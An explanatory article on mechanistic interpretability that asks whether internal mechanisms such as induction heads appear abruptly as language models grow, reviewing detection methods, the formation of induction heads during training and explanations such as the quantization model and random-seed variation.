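# Whether new internal mechanisms appear abruptly as language models grow

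## Mechanisms inside language models and how they are detected

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers choose the network's layout and training data, and training sets its internal numbers, called parameters. Nobody writes down the procedure by which the finished model arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure by examining the network's internals. Much of this work uses small models, which are easier to analyze, in the hope that the findings carry over to larger ones.

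Researchers have reported that some mechanisms appear suddenly once models reach a certain scale, and that smaller models have nothing like them. The main candidates are induction heads (parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier), planning ahead (settling on a later word before writing the words that lead to it) and latent multi-hop reasoning (combining facts without writing out the steps). Whether any of these is new in large models depends on what counts as a mechanism and how researchers find one.

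### From tokens to the next word

A competent model completes the sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets lay people inspect a model. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

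A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one and brings over the weighted average of the "value" vectors at those positions. At "of", a head might put most of its weight on the last token of "Colosseum" and so bring over information that earlier layers computed there. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and compresses the result back to the original length. MLPs often recall facts, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome.

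Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they work on; they add to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and the view of it as a channel that all components share goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

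where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. The last vector at "of" is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that any head or MLP has added at that position. A final step converts this sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and "Rome" comes out on top. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can take out or swap one contribution and let the rest of the computation run on. The order of the layers matters too: if one head depends on the output of another, the two must sit in different layers, so a model with a single layer cannot combine them.

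### Mechanism, circuit and feature

A mechanism is an identifiable computation inside a network that causes a given behaviour. When a model completes the Colosseum sentence with "Rome", for example, MLPs might add the location at "Colosseum", a head might carry it to "of", and later layers might convert it into a high score for "Rome". A model that had memorised the whole sentence from its training text could give the same answer through a different mechanism, so correct answers alone do not show which mechanism a model has.

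A circuit is the set of components that carries out a mechanism, along with the connections between them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information from one to the next.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents one concept, such as "Italy". Single neurons seldom do this because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for directions that run across many neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are places in the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Such a hypothesis can be correct but incomplete, because a network may represent the same concept in several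 forms. Finding one direction for "Italy" does not show that it is the only one.

### Methods, from the weakest evidence to the strongest

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. To test for "Italy", one would collect the activations at the names of many landmarks, label each with its country, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe names the right country for landmarks outside its training set, the activations contain that information. A flexible probe may get there by memorising, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first.

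Even the simplest probe may pick up information that the network never uses. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that prints only 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's activations early in the sequence, but the model doesn't need to represent them in advance, because the current number is enough to produce the next.

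*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed experimentally that probes can detect information a network does not need for its task. The networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, since it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and networks trained on mixed tenses scored about the same. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. In a companion test with random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. The filter used to select past-tense pairs agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, and the networks were older and simpler than today's language models,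 so the exact figures may not carry over. But in today's models too, a successful probe shows only that information is present, and finding out whether it affects the output requires an intervention.

Ablation is the crudest intervention. The researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value from some other input, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If the model no longer answers "Rome" when one head is ablated, this suggests the head mattered for that sentence. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because networks often carry the same information along several routes and later components can compensate for the loss. A drop in performance can also mislead, because zero may be far from any value the later layers received in training, and the unfamiliar input may itself cause the damage.

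Steering adds to an activation instead of removing part of it. The activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, such as sentences about France minus sentences about Italy. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the direction can influence the output. Barez and colleagues warn against treating this as an explanation, because the added vector may affect several features at once or work along a path the model does not ordinarily use.

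Activation patching avoids made-up values. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher overwrites some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output. (The literature also has the names causal tracing and interchange intervention for it.) The worked example of Lincroft and colleagues pairs the Colosseum sentence with one about the Eiffel Tower. They take the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 and put it into the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". That one activation was enough to carry the difference between the two answers. Its exact contribution is a subtraction,

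$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ measures the output, for example the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". Should $M$ fall from 4 to −1, the patch has an effect of 5. Repeating this over all layers and positions gives a map of where the decisive information sits at each stage. The map depends on some choices, though. In the experiments of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), on models of up to 6 billion parameters, a different measure or a different way of making the second input could lead to a different interpretation.

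Patching locates a computation but does not show which concepts it uses. To identify those, researchers train transcoders, auxiliary networks that take an MLP's input and predict its output with only a few internal units, called features, active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one concept, so a person can label it by reading the texts that activate it most. Researchers can then compute how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others on a given prompt. This produces a circuit of labeled features in which, for example, "Colosseum" raises "Italy", which raises "Rome". Hanna and Ameisen also apply ablation and steering to such features by switching them off or turning them up in the model itself.

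Transcoder circuits give the most detailed evidence available but also rest on the most assumptions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used version of the method, applied to an 18-layer model. According to Barez and colleagues, when transcoder outputs replaced all of the model's MLPs, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can make the match exact on a single prompt by holding the attention weights fixed and adding correction terms, but the circuit then does not explain why a head attends where it does.

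### What grows when a model grows

In this literature, model size means the number of parameters, which depends mostly on the length of the vectors in the residual stream (the width, $d$) and the number of layers ($L$). In a standard design, each layer has about $4d^2$ parameters in its attention heads and $8d^2$ in its MLP, so the model has roughly $12Ld^2$ in total. A model with twenty layers of width 1,000 has about 240 million parameters. Doubling the width or quadrupling the number of layers raises the total to 960 million. The two larger models are the same size, but the one with eighty layers can perform more computational steps in sequence. The number of training tokens, meaning the amount of text a model processes in training, is a separate choice, though developers often train larger models on more tokens.

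To study the effect of size, researchers compare several models from one family, called a size series. Hanna and Ameisen use five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Staying within a family removes many differences in design and training, but depth can still change from one model to the next. The steps are also coarse, with each model in this series between 1.75 and 2.8 times as large as the one before. A mechanism that formed gradually between 8 and 14 billion parameters would therefore look the same as one that formed all at once.

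### Four conditions for a new mechanism

The claim that a mechanism appears abruptly as models grow, with no counterpart in smaller models, has four parts, and evidence for one part is often weak evidence for the others.

To count as new, a mechanism must be absent below some size, not merely weak. Absence is harder to show than presence. A probe can fail to find information that is there, and a small model can fail at a task even though it has a weak version of the right circuit. Methods that look for features found in only one of two models also produce false positives, because the other model may represent the same concept along a different direction. Barez and colleagues advise treating every such feature as a hypothesis.

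The mechanism must also appear abruptly, and the choice of measure can make gradual change look abrupt. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap on a chart. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps in ability came from the choice of measure. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some cases but not in general, because sharp changes also appear in smooth measures. However, some of their evidence comes from single training runs, so it concerns training time more than model size. Even when a leap in behaviour is real, the mechanism behind it may have grown gradually. In small networks that learn modular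 arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face), the circuit for the general rule grows gradually while accuracy on new sums stays near chance, and then accuracy rises sharply.

A new mechanism can be attributed to model size only if differences in training time, data or architecture do not explain it. If a small model acquires the mechanism after more training, on different text, or with an additional layer but still few parameters, then size was not the limit. Testing this requires models that differ in one respect at a time, or copies saved at several points in training, which some developers now publish.

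Finally, the mechanism must have no counterpart in any smaller model, meaning no weaker or simpler version of the same mechanism. This is stricter than requiring that the mechanism itself be absent. Suppose a large model chooses a word ten tokens in advance and a small model does so only two tokens in advance. The small model lacks ten-token planning, but its two-token planning may well be the same mechanism over a shorter distance. In that case, a researcher who had understood the small model would recognise much of what the large one does.

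Induction heads, planning ahead and latent multi-hop reasoning each have to meet all four conditions, and they can fail different ones. For example, a mechanism that forms gradually over a tenfold range of model sizes is new in large models, but its appearance is not abrupt.

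## Abruptness in training and abruptness in size, tested on induction heads

A mechanism that "appears suddenly" may be abrupt in training or abrupt in size. It is abrupt in training if it goes from absent to present within a short stretch of a single model's training run, measured in tokens processed. Researchers track this using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A mechanism is abrupt in size if, among finished models, those below some size lack it and those just above that size have it.

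A mechanism can appear abruptly during training without appearing abruptly as models grow, and the reverse is also possible. If every model in a family acquired a mechanism at the same early point in training, finished models of every size would have it. A mechanism could also grow slowly throughout the training of every large model and never form in a small one. The two kinds of abruptness are easy to confuse because researchers use "emergence" and "phase change" for both. Induction heads are the best-documented case of a mechanism that arrives abruptly in training, and according to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), their arrival has become a standard reference point for claims about emergence during training. They are therefore a good test of how much abruptness in training implies about abruptness in size.

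### The circuit, step by step

The task is to predict token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, after "Mr Dursley", the next "Mr" should raise the probability of "Dursley". This has to work for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text, so memorised phrases do not help. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found a circuit for this task in models with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The circuit consists of one head in each layer.

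In the text A B C A, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at position 2 then contains "B" and, in a separate part of the vector, "preceded by A". Position 3 contains "C, preceded by B", and position 4 contains "A, preceded by C".

The induction head itself sits in a later layer. At position 4 it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 stands for "preceded by A". Query and key match at that position only, and most of the attention weight goes there. The head forms its values from the tokens themselves, so it brings "B" back to position 4, in a form that raises the score of B as the next token. An ordinary head at position $i$ scores an earlier position $j$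 by comparing the token $x_i$ with the token $x_j$. The induction head uses

$$s_{ij} = q(x_i)\cdot k(x_{j-1})$$

where $q$ and $k$ turn tokens into queries and keys. The previous-token head is needed only for the shift from $j$ to $j-1$.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour, because reading a circuit out of the parameters is much harder in models with MLPs. They give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and test each head for prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Copying means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The usual measurement is the prefix-matching score, which is the head's average attention weight on that following token and runs from 0 to 1.

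This definition covers more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different one. The earlier head finds previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions, and the induction head then attends one position later. Two models with the same score may therefore have different circuits.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a single-layer model, the key at each position can depend only on the token there and on the position, because no earlier layer has written the preceding token into the stream. A head at the final A can therefore look for particular tokens or for tokens at a particular distance, but not for tokens that came after an A. It can learn a fixed table of pairs, such as "at 'Mr', make 'Dursley' more likely if 'Dursley' occurred anywhere earlier". This helps with pairs that are common in the training text but not with new ones.

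*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. In outline, suppose that A may occupy any odd position in a text of length $N$, and that the even positions hold arbitrary tokens, one of which is the answer. In a single layer, the final position receives a weighted sum from the even positions, and each term depends on the final token and one even position, but not on where A is. The sum must contain the right answer for every place A might occupy, so it must encode all $N/2$ candidates at once. The layer must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is how *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the limit. The two-layer circuit only needs vectors long enough to tell tokens and positions apart.

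The theorem describes how size must scale, so it does not by itself rule out a wide one-layer model that works on short texts. The evidence against such a model comes from earlier experiments, in which one-layer models mostly failed to learn the task where two-layer models succeeded. Adding more than two layers does not seem to help as much. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even for induction heads that match on the last several tokens rather than only the last one.

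### The 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained 34 models once each and examined checkpoints from every run. The small models had one to six layers, with and without MLPs. Six larger ones ran from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. For each checkpoint they measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model improves at predicting a text as it gets further into it. Their score uses the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next:

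$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

The score stayed under 0.15 for roughly the first 2.5 billion training tokens. It had reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the true 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the true 50th.

In the same window, attention heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared, and the loss curve showed a bump, its only departure from a smooth convex shape during training. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ran checkpoints on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel. The models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier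 uses of "Mrs".

The pattern recurred in every model with more than one layer. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump, and acquired little in-context learning. The final in-context learning score was nearly the same in a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens.

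The checkpoints show how abrupt the change was more clearly for the small models than for the large ones. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, about 50 million tokens apart, and Olsson and colleagues place their change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The large models had 14 or 15 checkpoints each, spaced by doublings of the step count, so the four smallest of them have only one checkpoint inside the stated window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. The data show that induction heads formed early in the large models, at a similar point, but not whether they formed over a hundred million tokens or two billion.

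Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. The evidence is strong for small attention-only models. They ablated heads, removing them one at a time, and found that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They could also read the circuit directly from the parameters. In small models with MLPs, ablation still showed that the induction heads contributed, though in-context learning could also arise from MLPs and heads working together. They did no ablations on the large models. Their evidence for those was that the changes happened simultaneously and the curves resembled those of the small models, and they rated it as medium-strength and correlational.

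The main rival explanation is that the window marks the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that result, and a large model, with more heads, could form more of the others. This would affect only the claim about in-context learning. In large and small models alike, the prefix-matching score directly measures whether induction heads are present, which is enough to test whether they appear abruptly.

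One experiment went beyond observation. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key became a blend of the key at its own position and the key one position back:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single trainable number per head, and $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1. With twelve heads in the layer, the modification added twelve parameters to a model with millions. It supplies the shift that otherwise requires a previous-token head. One-layer models with blended keys went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models went through it earlier. Barez and colleagues present this as causal evidence about how the ability forms, which ablating a finished model cannot give because it shows only what the ability depends on afterwards.

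### Why the arrival is sudden

Since 2022, researchers have used much smaller experiments to look for the cause of the sudden change. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models to label images of handwritten characters. Each input showed two labelled images, then a third from the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random for every input, so a model could succeed only by finding the matching image and copying its label. Models first learned to guess between the two labels in the input, which gives 50% accuracy, and stayed at that level for a long time. Accuracy then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

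To find out what delayed the circuit's formation, Singh and colleagues developed a technique called clamping, in which they fixed part of the computation in its finished form from the first update and let the model learn the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left for training | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 updates |
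| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token forward, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching, copying the label | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying the label | The previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
| The previous-token step and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
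| The previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential decline |

The circuit therefore has three parts: the previous-token step, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label. A model can learn each part smoothly in isolation, but plateaus and jumps return when it has to learn two or more together. Earlier accounts concentrated on the first two parts and tended to treat copying as easy.

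Singh and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model in which the output is a product. Reduced to single numbers, training has to bring $abc$ to a target of 1 by lowering the squared error. The rate at which $a$ improves is then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about ninety times as high. Each part is of little use until the others work, so all three grow slowly at first. Every small gain in one speeds up the other two, until the product rises quickly.

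*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this picture. It describes a minimal two-layer model with 19 quantities and tracks them through training. Three grow large and together form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the correct label, and the third outputs that label. Removing the other quantities made the induction head form slightly faster.

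*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no sign of a burst of especially useful training text that could explain the jump in induction scores. It traced which training examples most influenced induction heads. These were spread evenly across the run, although the scores rose sharply within a narrow window. Influential examples from earlier or later stages also helped the heads develop when used in that window, more than random examples did, and the heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the window's examples. The paper concludes that progress accumulates steadily until it crosses a threshold.

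Singh's models had two layers and processed images, so it is only an inference that the same three parts control how quickly induction heads form in a large language model. If they do, the parts were growing well before the jump, as the circuit did in the modular-arithmetic networks, and the jump is poor evidence that induction heads had no precursors.

### What moves the onset and what prevents it

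The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens recurred at every size, but it depends on how developers set up the training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, with 2, 12 and 24 layers, on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the context size (the number of tokens in each training sequence) and the batch size (the number of sequences processed before each parameter update). They also included six models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family with published checkpoints from very early in training. Few other families have such early checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint, for example, comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch the transition.

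Across these 35 models, the number of updates before induction heads began to form fitted

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $C$ the context size and $T$ a constant of about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 sequences it gives about 1,300 updates, but these contain 170 million tokens. Larger batches and longer contexts therefore bring the onset forward when one counts updates and push it back when one counts tokens. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. That figure flatters the formula, since batch and context size enter the observed count as well. In cross-validation the fit was still good, with the formula explaining 80 to 90% of the variation in most tests on held-out models.

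Model size had no detectable effect on the onset. When Aoyama and colleagues included it in the regression, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. At the edges of that interval, a hundredfold increase in parameters would change the onset by less than a factor of two in either direction, so a modest effect remains possible. The evidence above 350 million parameters comes only from the Pythia models. All six used the same batch and context size, so they allow a clean comparison of model sizes, but only for that one combination.

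The constant may not carry over to other training recipes. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens, which implies batches of 128. For those values the formula gives an onset at roughly 370 million tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion they reported. The two studies define the onset differently and used different data. Olsson and colleagues also kept raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, until 1.5 billion tokens, and this may have delayed the onset.

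Some settings prevented induction heads altogether. None formed at context sizes of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. None formed when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens, even though batch and context size were the same as in runs where they did form. Above that level, more repetition produced stronger heads but did not clearly move the onset. To look at repetition more closely, Aoyama and colleagues trained about 60 two-layer models on artificial text and varied two properties of it. Frequency is the share of tokens that are a second occurrence of some A that had a B after it. Reliability is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed roughly where

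$$\text{reliability} > 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 10% the threshold is a reliability of about 37%, and at 1% it is about 89%. Near the threshold, other properties of the data also mattered, such as whether some tokens were much more common than others. Singh and colleagues also tied delays to particular parts of the circuit. More image classes slowed the learning of matching, more labels slowed the learning of copying, and either change delayed the jump.

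### When the task needs more than copying

Induction heads can only give an answer that already appears in the text. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a task where the answer does not appear. The model saw four labeled items and then a new item to label. The labels could follow any of three rules, so the model had to work out from the examples which rule applied. Two-layer models learned this in three jumps, each with its own circuit. At 30 to 40% accuracy, the model ignored the examples and relied on item-label pairs stored in its parameters. At about 75%, it also attended to the labels in the examples, but did not connect them to their items. At 100%, it joined each item to its label in the earlier layer, much as a previous-token head would, and combined these pairs in the later layer. With only one rule, accuracy rose in a single jump.

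The middle stage is instructive because it can disappear from view. Minegishi and colleagues calculated the accuracy it should give in a simplified version with two rules and as many labels as classes of item. Each item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears among the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. With $K$ classes and four examples this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model guesses:

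$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

The result is 79% for 8 classes, clearly above the 50% of the earlier stage, but only 52% for 128 classes. Consistent with this, models with many classes seemed to jump straight from the earliest stage to the last in the main experiments. A step between two mechanisms may therefore not show up in an accuracy curve because it barely improves accuracy.

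A smooth accuracy curve can hide abrupt changes inside a model. When each layer had two heads instead of one, accuracy rose without jumps, but the attention patterns still changed sharply, with one head settling on memorised pairs and the other on the examples. Large language models have hundreds of heads and mostly smooth loss curves, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that these curves may also hide abrupt changes. Their evidence comes from very small models.

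### The four conditions applied

Induction heads meet the requirement of being absent below some size, but only because one-layer models lack them. The evidence for this is unusually good, and includes failed training runs, an explanation of why the circuit cannot form, and a theorem about the resources needed to do without it. But the limit is on layers, not parameters. A wide one-layer model could have many more parameters than the 13-million-parameter, four-layer model in which Olsson and colleagues found induction heads, and it would still have no earlier layer to supply the shifted keys.

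Induction heads appear abruptly during training, and the choice of measure does not explain the abruptness. Aoyama and colleagues compared attention patterns, effects on the output score, the average rank of the correct token and accuracy, and all four changed sharply at about the same time. Accuracy lagged a little, as expected, because it doesn't rise until the correct token ranks first. As model size increases, there is a step between one layer and two, which could hardly have been gradual because layers come in whole numbers. Above two layers, models across a thousandfold range of parameter counts acquired induction heads at about the same point in training.

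Whether a model acquires induction heads depends on its architecture and training data rather than its size. Twelve extra parameters gave a one-layer model the same ability, while two-layer models trained on very short contexts or on text with too little repetition never acquired induction heads.

Induction heads do not meet the last condition, that no smaller model has a counterpart, in any model with more than two layers, because two-layer models already contain a simple version of the circuit. Researchers had worked out that version in detail before they looked for induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. Some heads in a model of that size also handle looser matches, such as translations, but whether they do more than the two-layer circuit is a separate question. The only real gap is between one-layer and two-layer models, because the nearest thing in a one-layer model is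 a memorised table of pairs, which is a different computation.

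## Why a mechanism can be missing from small models

One-layer models lack induction heads because they have no earlier layer to supply the shifted keys. The cause is less clear for most other size thresholds. A small model may have too few layers for the computation, or it may have used its limited capacity for things that lower its loss more. It may have had room for the mechanism but, by chance, not learned it in that particular training run. Or it may have a weak version that researchers missed because of how they scored it or which model sizes they tested. Only in this last case does the small model contain a version of the mechanism to study.

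### Too few layers

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it has to produce a token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, cites a formal result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a standard transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve inherently serial problems, in which the computation has to grow with the length of the input. One example is graph connectivity, which means deciding from a list of links between points whether a route leads from one point to another.

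The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not rule out a small model that combines two facts, which form a chain of fixed length. For short chains, the evidence is experimental. Pan and colleagues report that two 2025 studies, one by Yu and one by Guo and colleagues, found a minimum number of layers needed to complete the chain in particular multi-hop tasks. The minimum also depends on the method a model uses. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through trees, and its attention heads climbed one level per layer. A model that only did this could climb no more levels than it has layers, but theirs also worked on several stretches of the path in parallel, so it needed fewer layers.

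Testing for a depth limit requires varying the number of layers and the width separately. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did this with models that learned to count from one number to another, training them on sequences of length up to 30 and testing them at length 60. One-layer models were nearly perfect at the training length, but all of them failed at length 60 however wide they were, as we would expect if depth were the limit.

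More layers can also hurt. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained models on a task where each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. One layer was enough to solve it, but models with eight or twelve layers had not done so after 10,000 updates. A second task, in which the model had to work out from the text which of many rules applied, did need more than one layer.

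### Rarely useful skills come last

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, set out to reconcile two observations. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, as a power law in the number of parameters, yet particular abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Their proposal is that models learn in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or does not. Some quanta help with more of the training text than others, so a well-trained model acquires them in order of usefulness, and a larger model gets further down the list. Michaud and colleagues also assume that usefulness follows a power law. The share of text that needs quantum $k$ is then

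$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast usefulness falls off and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Let the loss on a piece of text be $b$ before the model has the relevant quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

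For example, if $\alpha = 1$, quantum 1 is used for 61% of the text, quantum 2 for 15%, and quantum 30 for about 0.07%. Suppose the loss is 5 without the relevant quantum and 1 with it, and each quantum takes up a million parameters.

| Parameters | Quanta learned | Text whose quantum is missing | Average loss | Loss on text that needs quantum 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 | 5 |
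| 20 million | 20 | 3.0% | 1.12 | 5 |
| 40 million | 40 | 1.5% | 1.06 | 1 |
| 80 million | 80 | 0.8% | 1.03 | 1 |

Each doubling of model size roughly halves the gap between the average loss and its floor of 1, so the overall curve is smooth. On text that needs quantum 30, the loss stays at 5 until the model reaches 30 million parameters, then drops to 1 at once. That drop lowers the average loss by less than 0.003, too little to see on a chart.

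The 20-million-parameter model in this example could have learned quantum 30, but twenty other quanta reduced its loss more. If the training text had required quantum 30 more often, a smaller model would have learned it. (Similarly, one conjecture is that models learn to plan ahead late because planning takes a lot of resources.) Some evidence suggests that thresholds do move in this way. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that explicit fine-tuning on a task can make the ability appear at smaller sizes.

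Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data built to fit its assumptions. The data contained 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string had an odd or an even sum. Networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had a rough minimum network size for learning it, but the average loss still followed a power law.

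Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Across six Pythia models the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the size lowers it by about 6%. A seventh, larger model broke the trend. On some individual tokens the loss dropped at a single size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that predicting most tokens depends on several quanta. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and they call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. They also tried to find quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly each would change the model's parameters in training. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the test is weak.

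The quantization model predicts the effect of model size better than the effect of training time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The quantization model also treats the quanta as independent, which they may not be. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from training checkpoints that models acquire component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. A small model may therefore lack a composite mechanism because it lacks one of that mechanism's parts.

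### Some training runs find it and others do not

Most size series contain only one trained model per size, so a threshold can appear by chance. Suppose the probability that a training run finds some mechanism is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. If a laboratory trains one model at each size, it has a 54% chance of seeing a clean threshold, with the mechanism absent from every model below it and present in every model above. A second laboratory could easily see the threshold at a different size.

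Zhao and colleagues tested for this by training each size many times from different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Their main task was adding long numbers, with 200 seeds per size, training problems up to length 35 and test problems of length 40. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that handled the longer problems and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. But the most common result jumped at one size, and a lab with one run per size would probably have reported that jump. On the counting task, they could pick one seed whose results jumped with size and another whose results rose almost linearly.

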